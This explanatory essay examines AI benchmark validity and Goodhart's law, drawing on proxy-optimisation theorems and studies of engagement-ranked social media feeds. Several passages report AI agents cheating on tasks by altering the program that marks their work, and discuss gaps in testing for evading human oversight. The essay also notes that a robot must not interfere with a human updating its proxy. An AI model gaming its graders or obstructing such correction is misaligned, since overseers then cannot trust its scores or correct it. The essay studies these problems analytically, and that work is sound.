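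The case for basing a benchmark's questions on people's searches depends on those same people using the model. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions about Western history correctly and 60% of questions about Kenyan history. On a benchmark where 90% of the questions are Western and the rest Kenyan, it scores 91.5%. A class in Nairobi that asks about Kenyan history 70% of the time and Western history 30% of the time would get correct answers to only 70.5% of its questions. The benchmark score is therefore a poor predictor of the model's accuracy for that class, regardless of one's views on justice.

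### Which work the tests include

Developers increasingly test agents, systems that use a browser or other software to carry out a task in several steps. They often present these agents as a way to make people more productive. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the 1,016 occupations in a US government database. They used a language model to assign a sample of the tasks to fields of work and skills. Two people checked 90 of the assignments and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

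Computing and mathematics, which account for only 7.6% of American employment, dominated the benchmarks. The work in this table's other fields can mostly be done on a computer too, so a need for computer-based tasks doesn't seem to explain the imbalance.

| Field of work | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
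| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

About 60 of the 19,179 examples in the comparison involved legal work. Most examples called for skills in getting information or working with computers, and few called for dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

Wang and colleagues think benchmarks test programming mainly because it is convenient. Programming tasks are easy to state, and a computer can check the answer. A manager deciding whether to close a branch, by contrast, may not find out for years whether she was right. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge a better argument for testing programming, which is that people use software in almost every field, so an agent that writes it well could speed up other work.

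OpenAI chose tasks by a more explicit standard for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product, and its tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Wang and colleagues found that no other benchmark in their collection covered a wider range of fields and skills, though GDPval contributed only 220 tasks.

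Under this rule, work is worth testing if it belongs to a sector of the economy with high output. A paid carer's wages add to GDP, but a daughter's unpaid care for her father doesn't, so unpaid care can't help a sector qualify, however many people provide it. The rule makes good sense for forecasting AI's effect on the economy, and the name GDPval makes the standard clear. But a GDPval score doesn't show how much of all useful human work AI can do.

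*JobBench* (2026), a benchmark whose subtitle describes aligning agents' work with "human will", objects that GDPval and similar tests are "scoped primarily by economic values" and framed around replacing workers. Choosing tasks by economic value can produce a different test from choosing them by what workers want. An accountant might be glad to hand over her expense forms but want to keep advising clients. If the advice brings in far more money, a benchmark based on revenue would put it ahead of the forms, which reverses the order she would choose.

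The objection fits GDPval better than it fits agent benchmarks in general. Wang and colleagues also compared agent benchmarks with total pay in each field and found that the benchmarks don't follow economic value either. Management accounts for a great deal of total pay but hardly appears in them.

Some gaps concern safety. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities listed under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant questions, 61.6% dealt with a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% with reliability. None dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI without human help. The analysis covered public benchmarks, so companies and governments may be testing for these abilities in private.

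### What counts as passing

Even after the tasks are chosen, someone has to decide what counts as success. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a system's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the system can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The result can depend on how the testers treat attempts in which the system cheats, for example by altering the program that marks its work.

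The testers could count attempts that involve cheating as failures, so that an attempt succeeds only if the system does the task by legitimate means. They could discard them and calculate the success rate from the rest. Or they could count them as successes, which gives the system credit for any attempt that reaches the required result.

Invented numbers show how far apart the answers can be. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of each length.

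| Task length | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating | Success rate if cheating fails | Success rate if discarded | Success rate if cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 50 | 20 | 30 | **50%** | 71% | 80% |
| 70 hours | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30% | **50%** | 70% |
| 300 hours | 10 | 50 | 40 | 10% | 17% | **50%** |

The time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate is 50%. This model's time horizon is 10, 70 or 300 hours, even though the model, the tasks and what happened in each attempt are the same for all three figures.

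Each rule suits a different question. A client who would refuse work done by cheating should count cheating as failure. Someone who wants to know how often a system can reach a goal by any method, such as a security team, may have reason to count it as success. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the others if it hadn't cheated. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the score will overstate its ability.

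Testers can check that assumption by closing the loophole and running the tasks again. But that doesn't settle what counts as cheating, which is itself a thick concept. If a model finds a published solution on the web and adapts it, one tester might call that cheating and another might call it research.

More routine scoring rules also involve judgements. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks score at least some answers by exact matching, so a correct date in the wrong format can count as a mistake. That is reasonable if the answer has to go into a database, but harsh if a person will read it. Caban cites an airline booking test in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, so the scoring presumably didn't match what the test's makers meant by skill at booking flights.

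When people or other models judge the answers, the judges may disagree. Of 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 did not report how much more often the judges agreed than they would by chance. He chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of problem, so the proportion may differ across the field.

### When a few questions decide the ranking

As models improve, they all start to answer the easier questions correctly, and those questions stop affecting the order in which the models rank. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express this in a formula for a benchmark's validity at time $t$:

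$$B_t = \sum_j \omega_j\,\phi(\theta_j - c_t)\,(1 - z_j)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the difficulty of question $j$ and $c_t$ is the ability of the best models. The function $\phi$ is largest when the two are equal, because a question that all the leading models get right, or all get wrong, can't distinguish between those models. $z_j$ is the extent to which developers or their models already know the question, and $\omega_j$ is a weight for how much the question matters.

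Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and all the leading models get the same 950 right. The other 50 decide the ranking. If number theorists wrote 40 of them, the ranking mostly measures skill in number theory, though the test's makers still call it a test of general knowledge and give every question one point.

Esposito and Zhang expect the cost of replacing benchmark questions that are no longer useful to rise, since fewer people can write questions that are difficult for the best models. They also argue that private firms will spend too little on good questions, because a firm pays the whole cost of a valid benchmark but gets only part of the benefit. These conclusions follow from their assumptions about costs and benefits. Their pay data on over 1,000 professionals can support the claim that such experts are scarce, but doesn't test their whole economic model.

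The validity score measures how well a benchmark distinguishes leading models, but a question can matter for other reasons. If every leading model refuses to help someone poison a neighbour, a question about poisoning doesn't help rank them, but a regulator would still want to keep it in case the next model fails.

Branford and Kraft worry about who pays for hard benchmarks. They report that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI and Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, kept the arrangement secret until OpenAI announced o3, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Branford and Kraft also quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said the results for Meta's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks.

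They argue more broadly that the rewards of doing well on benchmarks, such as prestige, citations and trust, go increasingly to rich companies, and that this can be unjust even if nobody intends it. Smaller laboratories can't afford to compete, and users the tests leave out get systems that work less well for them. Secrecy about funding is a good reason to distrust a benchmark, though the FrontierMath case doesn't by itself show that o3's score was wrong. Branford and Kraft go too far when they infer from Bean and colleagues' review that many benchmarks are "largely useless". The review found that nearly half the articles give no evidence of validity, but a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was.

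### If the scores rise together

A defender of current benchmarks could reply that the choice of tasks makes little difference to the rankings. If the models that are best at programming are also best at law, a programming test will rank them in much the same order as a law test, and choosing tasks for convenience would do little harm.

Psychologists have a version of this argument. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a single hidden factor, *g*, to capture what the scores have in common. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li report that current research attributes nearly half the variation in IQ scores to *g*. Some psychologists want to study *g* instead of intelligence because they can define it statistically without arguing about what counts as intelligent. Bean and colleagues note that researchers are now applying similar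 methods to language models. They cite a 2024 study in which Ilić and Gignac present evidence of "interrelated cognitive-like capabilities" and ask in the title whether these indicate general intelligence or achievement.

But researchers can find a common factor only in the tests they include. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li quote the psychologist Ian Deary, who says there have long been worries that the nature of *g* might vary from one set of tests to another. The same worry applies to agents. A factor drawn from the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues collected would mostly reflect what programming tasks have in common, and it could reveal very little about skill in dealing with people. It might still predict that skill. To find out, researchers would have to build good tests of the skill and see whether those tests rank the models in the same order as the factor does.

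Two tests can also be highly correlated and still put the models that buyers are choosing between in a different order. Suppose six models take a programming test and a law test.

| Model | Programming | Law |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 22 |
| B | 35 | 33 |
| C | 50 | 52 |
| D | 80 | 83 |
| E | 82 | 81 |
| F | 84 | 79 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.99, mainly because A, B and C are weak at everything. A law firm would consider only D, E and F, and the programming test ranks those three in exactly the wrong order. Differences this small might be due to chance, which is one reason to want the statistical tests that most benchmark articles leave out.

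Even a perfect correlation would only preserve the models' ranking. If every model scored 40 points lower in Swahili than in English, an English test would still rank them correctly for Swahili speakers, but its scores could mislead readers into thinking the best model was good enough for those speakers to use.

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", since these systems answer expert science questions yet struggle to count the objects in a picture. This unevenness counts against summarising what a system can do with one number. It is also a problem for Esposito and Zhang's formula, which places every model and every question on a single scale of difficulty. There could still be a common factor, because a factor can account for much of the variation in scores and leave plenty unexplained.

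Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that the same scores can support several descriptions of an ability. A model that answers a set of legal questions correctly might be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at answering questions when given the relevant text. Both descriptions fit every answer, and adding more questions of the same kind won't show which is right. The two descriptions lead to different predictions about how the model will do when a lawyer asks it to find the current law. Companies that sold AI tools for legal research claimed that the tools' design kept them from inventing information, but researchers later tested them and found invented information in answers to more than 17% of queries.

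The correlation may also depend on how developers have improved their models so far. If they have usually made them larger and trained them on more text of every kind, scores on programming and law would tend to rise together. A developer who trains only on programming problems could raise the programming score without changing the law score.

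## How unrecorded goods are lost when a measure is optimised

Training a model only on programming problems may leave its law score unchanged or lower it. If both skills draw on the same limited capacity, the model may get better at programming by getting worse at law, and a developer who looks only at the programming score won't see the loss.

In the early 1970s, central bankers who wanted to control inflation set targets for quantities that had a stable relationship with it. As Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recount in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, the relationship broke down in most cases once the quantity became a target. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to a profile of him in *Central Banking*, this sentence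 is the source of Goodhart's law. The law's best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

### Four variants

There are several reasons why a measure might break down in this way. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

- *Regressional:* anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for whatever separates it from the goal, so a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone (an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019)) gets very tall players who are not the best ones.
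- *Extremal:* pushing a measure to extreme values can take it outside the range in which people observed its relationship with the goal, as when someone extrapolates wind speeds near the ground to heights where the air behaves differently.
- *Causal:* someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal, as when a model learns to write longer answers because informative answers tend to be long, a case that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes.
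- *Adversarial:* other people with different aims exploit the measure, as in the story (possibly a legend) that Indians bred cobras after the colonial government offered a reward for dead ones.

These mechanisms often occur together. They also leave open whether the measure contains errors or omits something people value, which matters for any remedy. A hotel that asks guests to rate their stay might get careless answers, or it might get accurate ratings that leave out how its cleaners are treated, because no guest was asked about that.

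### When the measure contains errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study errors with a simple model:

$$M = G + \xi$$

Here $G$ is the true goal, $M$ is the measure and $\xi$ is the discrepancy between them. Optimising means keeping only the options with the highest $M$. The question is how the average $G$ of those options changes as the selection gets stricter.

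Optimising an imperfect measure may lead to disappointment but no harm. Suppose applicants' ability and the errors in their test scores are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. Applicants who score 20 points above average will then be, on average, only 10 points above the mean in ability. An employer who knows this can estimate an applicant's ability by halving the score's distance from the mean, and she should still hire the top scorer. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat.

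But the result depends on how often very large errors occur. An error is *heavy-tailed* if very large values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose a developer generates many answers to a question, half of them good ($G = 1$) and half bad ($G = 0$). A grading program scores each answer as $G$ plus an error, and the developer keeps only the answers whose scores reach a pass mark. The table compares three kinds of error with the same standard deviation, about 0.43. With the power-law error, the chance of an error of at least $x$ is $(0.5/x)^3$ for any $x$ above 0.5.

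| Pass mark | Good answers among those kept, normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 99.8% | 91% | 96% |
| 2 | Over 99.9% | 91% | 89% |
| 5 | Nearly 100% | 91% | 66% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 91% | 58% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 91% | 51% |

With the power-law error, a moderate pass mark works very well and a strict one is nearly useless. To reach a mark of 2, a good answer needs an error of at least 1, while a bad answer needs an error of at least 2, which is eight times less likely. To reach a mark of 10, they need errors of at least 9 and at least 10. The first is only about 1.4 times as likely as the second, so a score of 10 is evidence of a huge error but tells us little about quality. With a normal error, an error of at least 10 is vastly rarer than one of at least 9, so good answers keep a great advantage however high the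 mark.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results of this kind for goals that vary evenly between 0 and 1. With an exponential error, the average goal rises and then levels off as optimisation increases. They call this a weak Goodhart effect, because further optimisation is useless. With a power-law error, the average goal rises and then falls, which they call a strong effect, because further optimisation is harmful. Their analysis suggests that the harm can start early. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, keeping fewer than about half the options can be counterproductive. Even at 0.99, keeping fewer than 14% can be counterproductive.

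Those figures depend on the goal having an upper limit. If the goal is also heavy-tailed, but less so than the error, the harm can start much later. In one simulated case, it starts only when about one option in four million survives the selection. If the goal has the heavier tail, the measure keeps improving as the selection gets stricter, because an extremely high score is then probably due to an extremely good option.

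In the table, the share of good answers never falls below the 50% that the developer would get by picking at random. This is because the error there is independent of the goal, so too much optimisation loses the benefit of the measure but does no worse than ignoring it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the result can be worse when the error depends on the goal. In the case they construct, the errors have an average of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, so an auditor who checked only those two statistics would find nothing wrong. But very large errors are more common among worse options, and the average goal value of the selected options falls without limit as the selection gets stricter.

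*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the error are independent, and works through two cases. In the first, both are normal and may be correlated, and the goal varies more than the error. The correlation between measure and goal among the selected options shrinks to zero, but the goal itself keeps rising, so the paper calls the effect benign. A falling correlation therefore does not by itself show that optimisation has become harmful. In the second case, the error is heavy-tailed and the largest errors belong to options with a low goal. Strict selection then drives the goal to its minimum of zero. Surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling the pass mark cuts the average goal to about a quarter with one setting of the tail, and to an eighth with a lighter tail. The effect of selection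 therefore depends on which options have the large errors as well as on how common those errors are.

These results are all theorems about assumed distributions. They show what could happen, but not how often real measures have heavy-tailed errors, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for research on that. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple recommendation system whose designers underestimate how strongly its past suggestions shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The version that did best on the measure gave a satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the version that satisfied the user most. They caution that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about practice.

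### When the measure leaves something out

Even a measure without any errors can fail if people care about something it doesn't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this with a human who wants to improve the world and a robot that does the work. The model has four parts:

1. A state of the world $s$ has $L$ attributes that the human cares about. Her utility $U(s)$ rises whenever any of them rises.
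2. Resources are limited. A state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute, and each attribute $s_i$ has a minimum $b_i$.
3. The human gives the robot a proxy $\tilde{U}$ that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$. The proxy rises with each attribute it mentions.
4. The robot changes the world gradually, and eventually gets the proxy as high as the resources allow.

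The human knows nothing else about how the robot will behave. The robot has no reason to protect an attribute that the proxy omits, because the proxy is its only information about what she wants.

By Theorem 1, if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Suppose instead that an omitted attribute, say the quiet of a neighbourhood, were still above its minimum. Every attribute uses some resources, so lowering this one slightly would free some, which the robot could use to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would give a possible state with a higher proxy value, so the robot could not have settled on the original state.

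The theorem shows that, under heavy optimisation, the robot will give up any amount of a good with zero weight, such as privacy in the firm's score, for even a tiny gain in a good that the score includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this may not be bad overall. If the human cares only slightly about quiet, everything else she gets could make up for losing all of it. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the loss eventually outweighs the gains, which is that for any level of utility, the possible states at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring the human below any level of utility you name, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition doesn't hold, this guarantee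 fails for at least one incomplete proxy and one way of optimising it.

The argument for the main direction resembles the proof of Theorem 1. Among the acceptable states, meaning those that reach the named level of utility, one has the highest proxy. From there, the robot can raise the proxy further by sacrificing some of the omitted attribute. The highest proxy overall therefore lies outside the set of acceptable states, and a robot that keeps approaching it must leave the set.

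The condition is fairly natural. Under some technical assumptions, it holds when each further unit of a good brings less utility than the last for the resources it takes. For example, most people would give up a little sleep to make their first friend, but not their five-hundredth.

The assumption that an omitted good can fall far enough is harder to meet. A library can't own fewer than zero poetry books, which limits the damage if it stops buying them, but a person's health or a country's security can fall much further.

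### A recommendation system with four aims

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put revenue and quality in the proxy.

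The next table shows one possible path. It also assumes that no attribute can fall below zero, which the original example does not. It lists the attributes in the order revenue, quality, diversity, well-being.

| State | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers' choice of proxy was sensible at the start, because revenue and quality were low. By the second row, the system has gained 8 points of revenue and quality and lost 4 points of diversity and well-being. The trade becomes a bad one between the second and third rows, where the system gains 4 points and loses 8. In the last step, it destroys all the remaining diversity and well-being to raise the proxy by 0.14.

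The proxy rises with every row, so a designer who watches only the proxy sees steady improvement. In the notation of the error model, the discrepancy $\xi = M - G$ is minus the sum of diversity and well-being, so it goes from −14 to −10 to −2 to 0. In the last row the proxy equals true utility because no diversity or well-being is left for it to omit, and anyone who checked its accuracy only then would have found no error.

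The outcome also depends on how many attributes the designers leave out. If the proxy adds up $J$ of the four attributes, full optimisation brings true utility to $10\sqrt{J}$, which is 10 for one attribute, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. A proxy with three attributes ends above the starting utility of 16, even though the omitted attribute falls to zero. This is possible only because attributes cannot fall below zero. Without such a floor, Theorem 2 can apply even to a proxy that omits one good out of a hundred.

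Suppose instead that the system starts at (0, 0, 5, 5), with a utility of 10. The squares add up to only 50, so half the resources are unused. The robot can raise revenue and quality to 5 each without lowering diversity or well-being, which doubles utility to 20. If it continues, it ends at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) as before, with a utility of 14.1. The designers are then better off than when they started, whereas starting at (1, 1, 7, 7) left them worse off. But in both cases they end with no diversity and no well-being, and would have done better to stop earlier.

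### Paying people for what can be measured

Economists had studied a human version of this problem, and AI designers could draw on their work. In a debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, supporters said teachers would work harder, while opponents said they would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when the opponents are right.

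In their model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills and higher-order thinking, and the tests measure only basic skills, with some error. The teacher does some of both even without a bonus. The school chooses how much to pay for each point on the tests, and the best rate is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,\dfrac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - \dfrac{C_{12}^2}{C_{22}}\right)}$$

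$B_1$ and $B_2$ are how much the school gains from a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking, respectively. The $C$ terms describe how the teacher's personal cost changes with effort. The ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the amount of effort on thinking that the teacher drops for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. The denominator lowers the bonus if the tests are noisy (high $\sigma^2$) and the teacher dislikes risk (high $r$).

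If the teacher doesn't mind risk, the denominator is 1. Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth £30 to the school and an extra hour on thinking is worth £40. If each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour on thinking, the best bonus is £30 − £20 = £10 an hour. If it displaces a whole hour, the formula gives −£10, so the school should pay no bonus, however accurate the tests are. The two kinds of teaching might instead help each other. If each extra hour on basic skills led the teacher to spend a further quarter of an hour on thinking, the best bonus would be £40 an hour, more than the basic skills are worth by themselves.

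Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain why contracts for work on people's homes rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Suppose a builder can divide his attention however he likes between speed, which the owner can measure, and care, which she can't. If the job is worthless without care, she should pay a fixed price, because any bonus for speed would draw all his attention to speed. With a fixed price he has no reason to prefer either, and the model assumes that he enjoys a certain amount of work and is willing to divide it between them as she wishes.

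That solution works only if the builder does some good work without a reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot helps the human only by pursuing the proxy, so without the reward it would do no work. The more useful lesson for designers of AI systems is that it can make sense to weaken the incentive for an accurately measured task when a competing task has no measure.

Another remedy is to split the job. A school could pay one teacher by results to teach basic skills and give another a fixed salary to run debates. Neither teacher would then have to choose between the two tasks.

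Thomas and Uminsky summarise a study of the government's health targets for English hospitals in the 2000s, which included a limit on waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations, which the waiting-time target did not measure, so that they could move staff to the emergency department. Others made patients wait in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds, which improved the figures without improving care. Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but when researchers asked the patients, only 69% said they had been seen within that time.

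### When leaving something out does no harm

Every measure leaves something out, and most do no damage that anyone notices. The models suggest several reasons.

A recommendation system may have *slack*, meaning unused resources that let it improve revenue and quality without reducing diversity. Slack protects diversity only until it runs out, and only if the system uses it up before starting to reduce diversity.

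The omitted good may also be *complementary* to a measured one. Suppose a government pays a school according to its pupils' reading scores. Hungry children learn badly, so the school has a reason to provide breakfast even though nobody measures hunger. Theorem 1 doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that less of any good always frees resources for the others, whereas cutting breakfast would lower the scores. But this only partly protects children from hunger, because the school has no reason to feed a hungry child who already reads well, or to serve dinner in the holidays.

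The optimisation may also be light. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the system improves true utility until it reaches (5, 5, 5, 5). In the table of good and bad answers, if the error is heavy-tailed, a pass mark of 1.5 works much better than one of 10. Thomas and Uminsky mention a proposal for light optimisation called a quantilizer, which chooses at random among options, favouring better ones, instead of always taking the one with the highest score. The method gives a lower score and needs a safe set of options to choose from.

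With light optimisation, it is hard to know when to stop. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that there must be a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. The examples here support their premise in one respect, since nothing unusual happens to the proxy when utility peaks. Their claim that serious harm is plausibly the default under strong optimisation is harder to assess, because it depends on the nature of the discrepancies in real systems. Someone who has no idea where the breaking point is could also set the limit well past it, or so low that most of the benefit is lost.

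Designers can sometimes avoid the guess by protecting the omitted goods directly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot must keep every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is an equal gain in true utility. The possible gain depends on how many resources are unused at the start. From (0, 0, 5, 5) the robot would go to (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state. From (1, 1, 7, 7) it couldn't improve anything, because diversity and well-being already use up nearly all the resources. The rule is also hard to apply, since the robot would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it.

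### Changing the proxy along the way

People usually revisit the targets they set, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the human check the state of the world at regular intervals and give the robot a new proxy or switch it off.

This doesn't help with a robot that behaves as badly as the model allows. Such a robot could destroy a huge amount of an omitted good in the first moment for a negligible gain in the proxy, so the human's safest choice is never to start it. The paper then assumes that the robot is *efficient*, meaning it sacrifices an omitted good only when doing so increases a mentioned good.

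With an efficient robot, the human should choose the attributes she currently cares about most. The model makes this precise with the *sensitivity* of an attribute, which is the utility she gets from a little more of it, divided by the resources that it takes:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

In the recommendation example, an attribute's sensitivity is $1/(2s_i)$. At (1, 1, 7, 7), sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being. By Theorem 3, if the proxy consists of the most sensitive attributes, any gain in the proxy raises true utility as long as the state stays close enough to where it was. Revenue and quality were therefore the right proxy at the start. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1 and the human should stop. If the system has already reached (7, 7, 1, 1), she should switch to diversity and well-being.

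The guarantee holds only if she updates the proxy before the robot has moved far, so a faster robot needs more frequent updates. The robot also must not interfere with her ability to make them.

Updating works even better with a ban on side effects. At each step, the human puts the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot leaves the others alone. From (1, 1, 7, 7), she might start with revenue and diversity, which the robot would bring to 5 each, giving the state (5, 1, 5, 7) and a utility of 18. Next she chooses quality and well-being, and the robot reaches (5, 5, 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method always leads to the best possible state, given their assumptions about $U$ and $C$.

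The proxy never included more than two attributes at a time, but every attribute was in it at some point, and the human had to know how much she cared about each. Updating the proxy therefore helps most when designers can measure any one thing they value but can't list them all at once. It helps less if nobody can measure the community's well-being. The designers could still switch the system off at (5, 5, 5, 5), but only if they could tell that well-being had become as important to them as revenue.

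### Value judgements and proxy failure

Theorem 1 holds regardless of why a good was left out of the proxy. If the designers of the recommendation system leave out well-being, the robot drives it to its minimum, whether they judged it unimportant, couldn't measure it or never thought of it. A proxy can therefore fail even when nobody judged the omitted good unimportant.

A value-laden choice of measure also need not lead to failure. Suppose a city council decides that children's health matters more than the taste of the water, and pays a contractor for each home where he gets the lead in the tap water below a safe level. Its inspectors test the taps without warning him, and he replaces the lead pipes. The council made moral judgements when it chose what to measure and what level was safe, but replacing the pipes both improves the measure and makes the children safer. The measure omits taste,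 which the new pipes don't make worse.

A proxy can also fail when nobody disagrees about values. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. Suppose an energy company uses such gauges to find the windiest of 200 hills. Everyone agrees on what wind speed is and that the company wants more of it. The gauges rank 199 hills correctly, but they read so low on the windiest one that the company builds its turbines somewhere else.

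## Evidence from systems trained or judged on recorded signals

Better instruments would have corrected the wind gauges' errors, but they would not have helped the recommendation system, which failed because its data left something out. Choosing a remedy for a real system requires knowing what its operators recorded, what they left out and how strongly they optimised for what they recorded. Outsiders can rarely learn all of this, but there is enough evidence about social media feeds, chatbots and programming agents to begin answering these questions.

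### Ranking tweets by engagement

In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would retweet a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. Twitter's experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with tweets in chronological order, so the company had raised what it recorded. But engagement is only indirect evidence that someone wants to see a tweet, since a user may spend two minutes on an insulting tweet because they are writing an angry reply.

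In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied whether Twitter users wanted what the algorithm showed them. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

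The table gives the average difference between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Their own feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

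The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier and more hostile than the most recent tweets, and they left people thinking worse of their opponents. People still wanted to see the algorithm's choices slightly more, except when the tweets were political. These differences were all modest. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey.

Some of the difference may have nothing to do with engagement. An earlier version of the paper, with the same title (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), reports that Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in the algorithm's lists and 151 times in the chronological ones. His tweets filled about 8% of the places in the algorithm's lists. During the study, the newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had added code to boost his tweets, which Musk denied. If the allegation is true, that part of the feed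 reflected the wishes of Twitter's owner rather than predicted engagement.

The researchers then tried ranking tweets by what people said they wanted. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and kept the ten that person most wanted to see. These were happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, but nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The remaining tweets were less hostile towards the reader's own side but about as hostile towards the other side.

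One would expect this, because the question asked each reader only what she wanted to see, not how it affected anyone else. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those that weren't hostile, readers saw much less hostility and no more of their own side. The change added the researchers' own judgement about hostility to the ranking, but only where a reader had expressed no preference between two tweets.

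The drawback may also have come from the small pool of tweets. The algorithm had chosen about half of them, so the pool may have held few civil tweets from opponents. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds. These feeds resembled the engagement-maximising feed even less than random ones did, but exposed them to opposing views about as much. How a platform asks people what they want also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed based on an interview about their wishes 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time. When other participants set out their wishes through a structured manual procedure instead, the split was 33% to 28%.

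A later study of the same site, now called X, suggests that engagement can be a misleading guide to people's values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 Americans about their personal values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. People's own values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those in posts the algorithm promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

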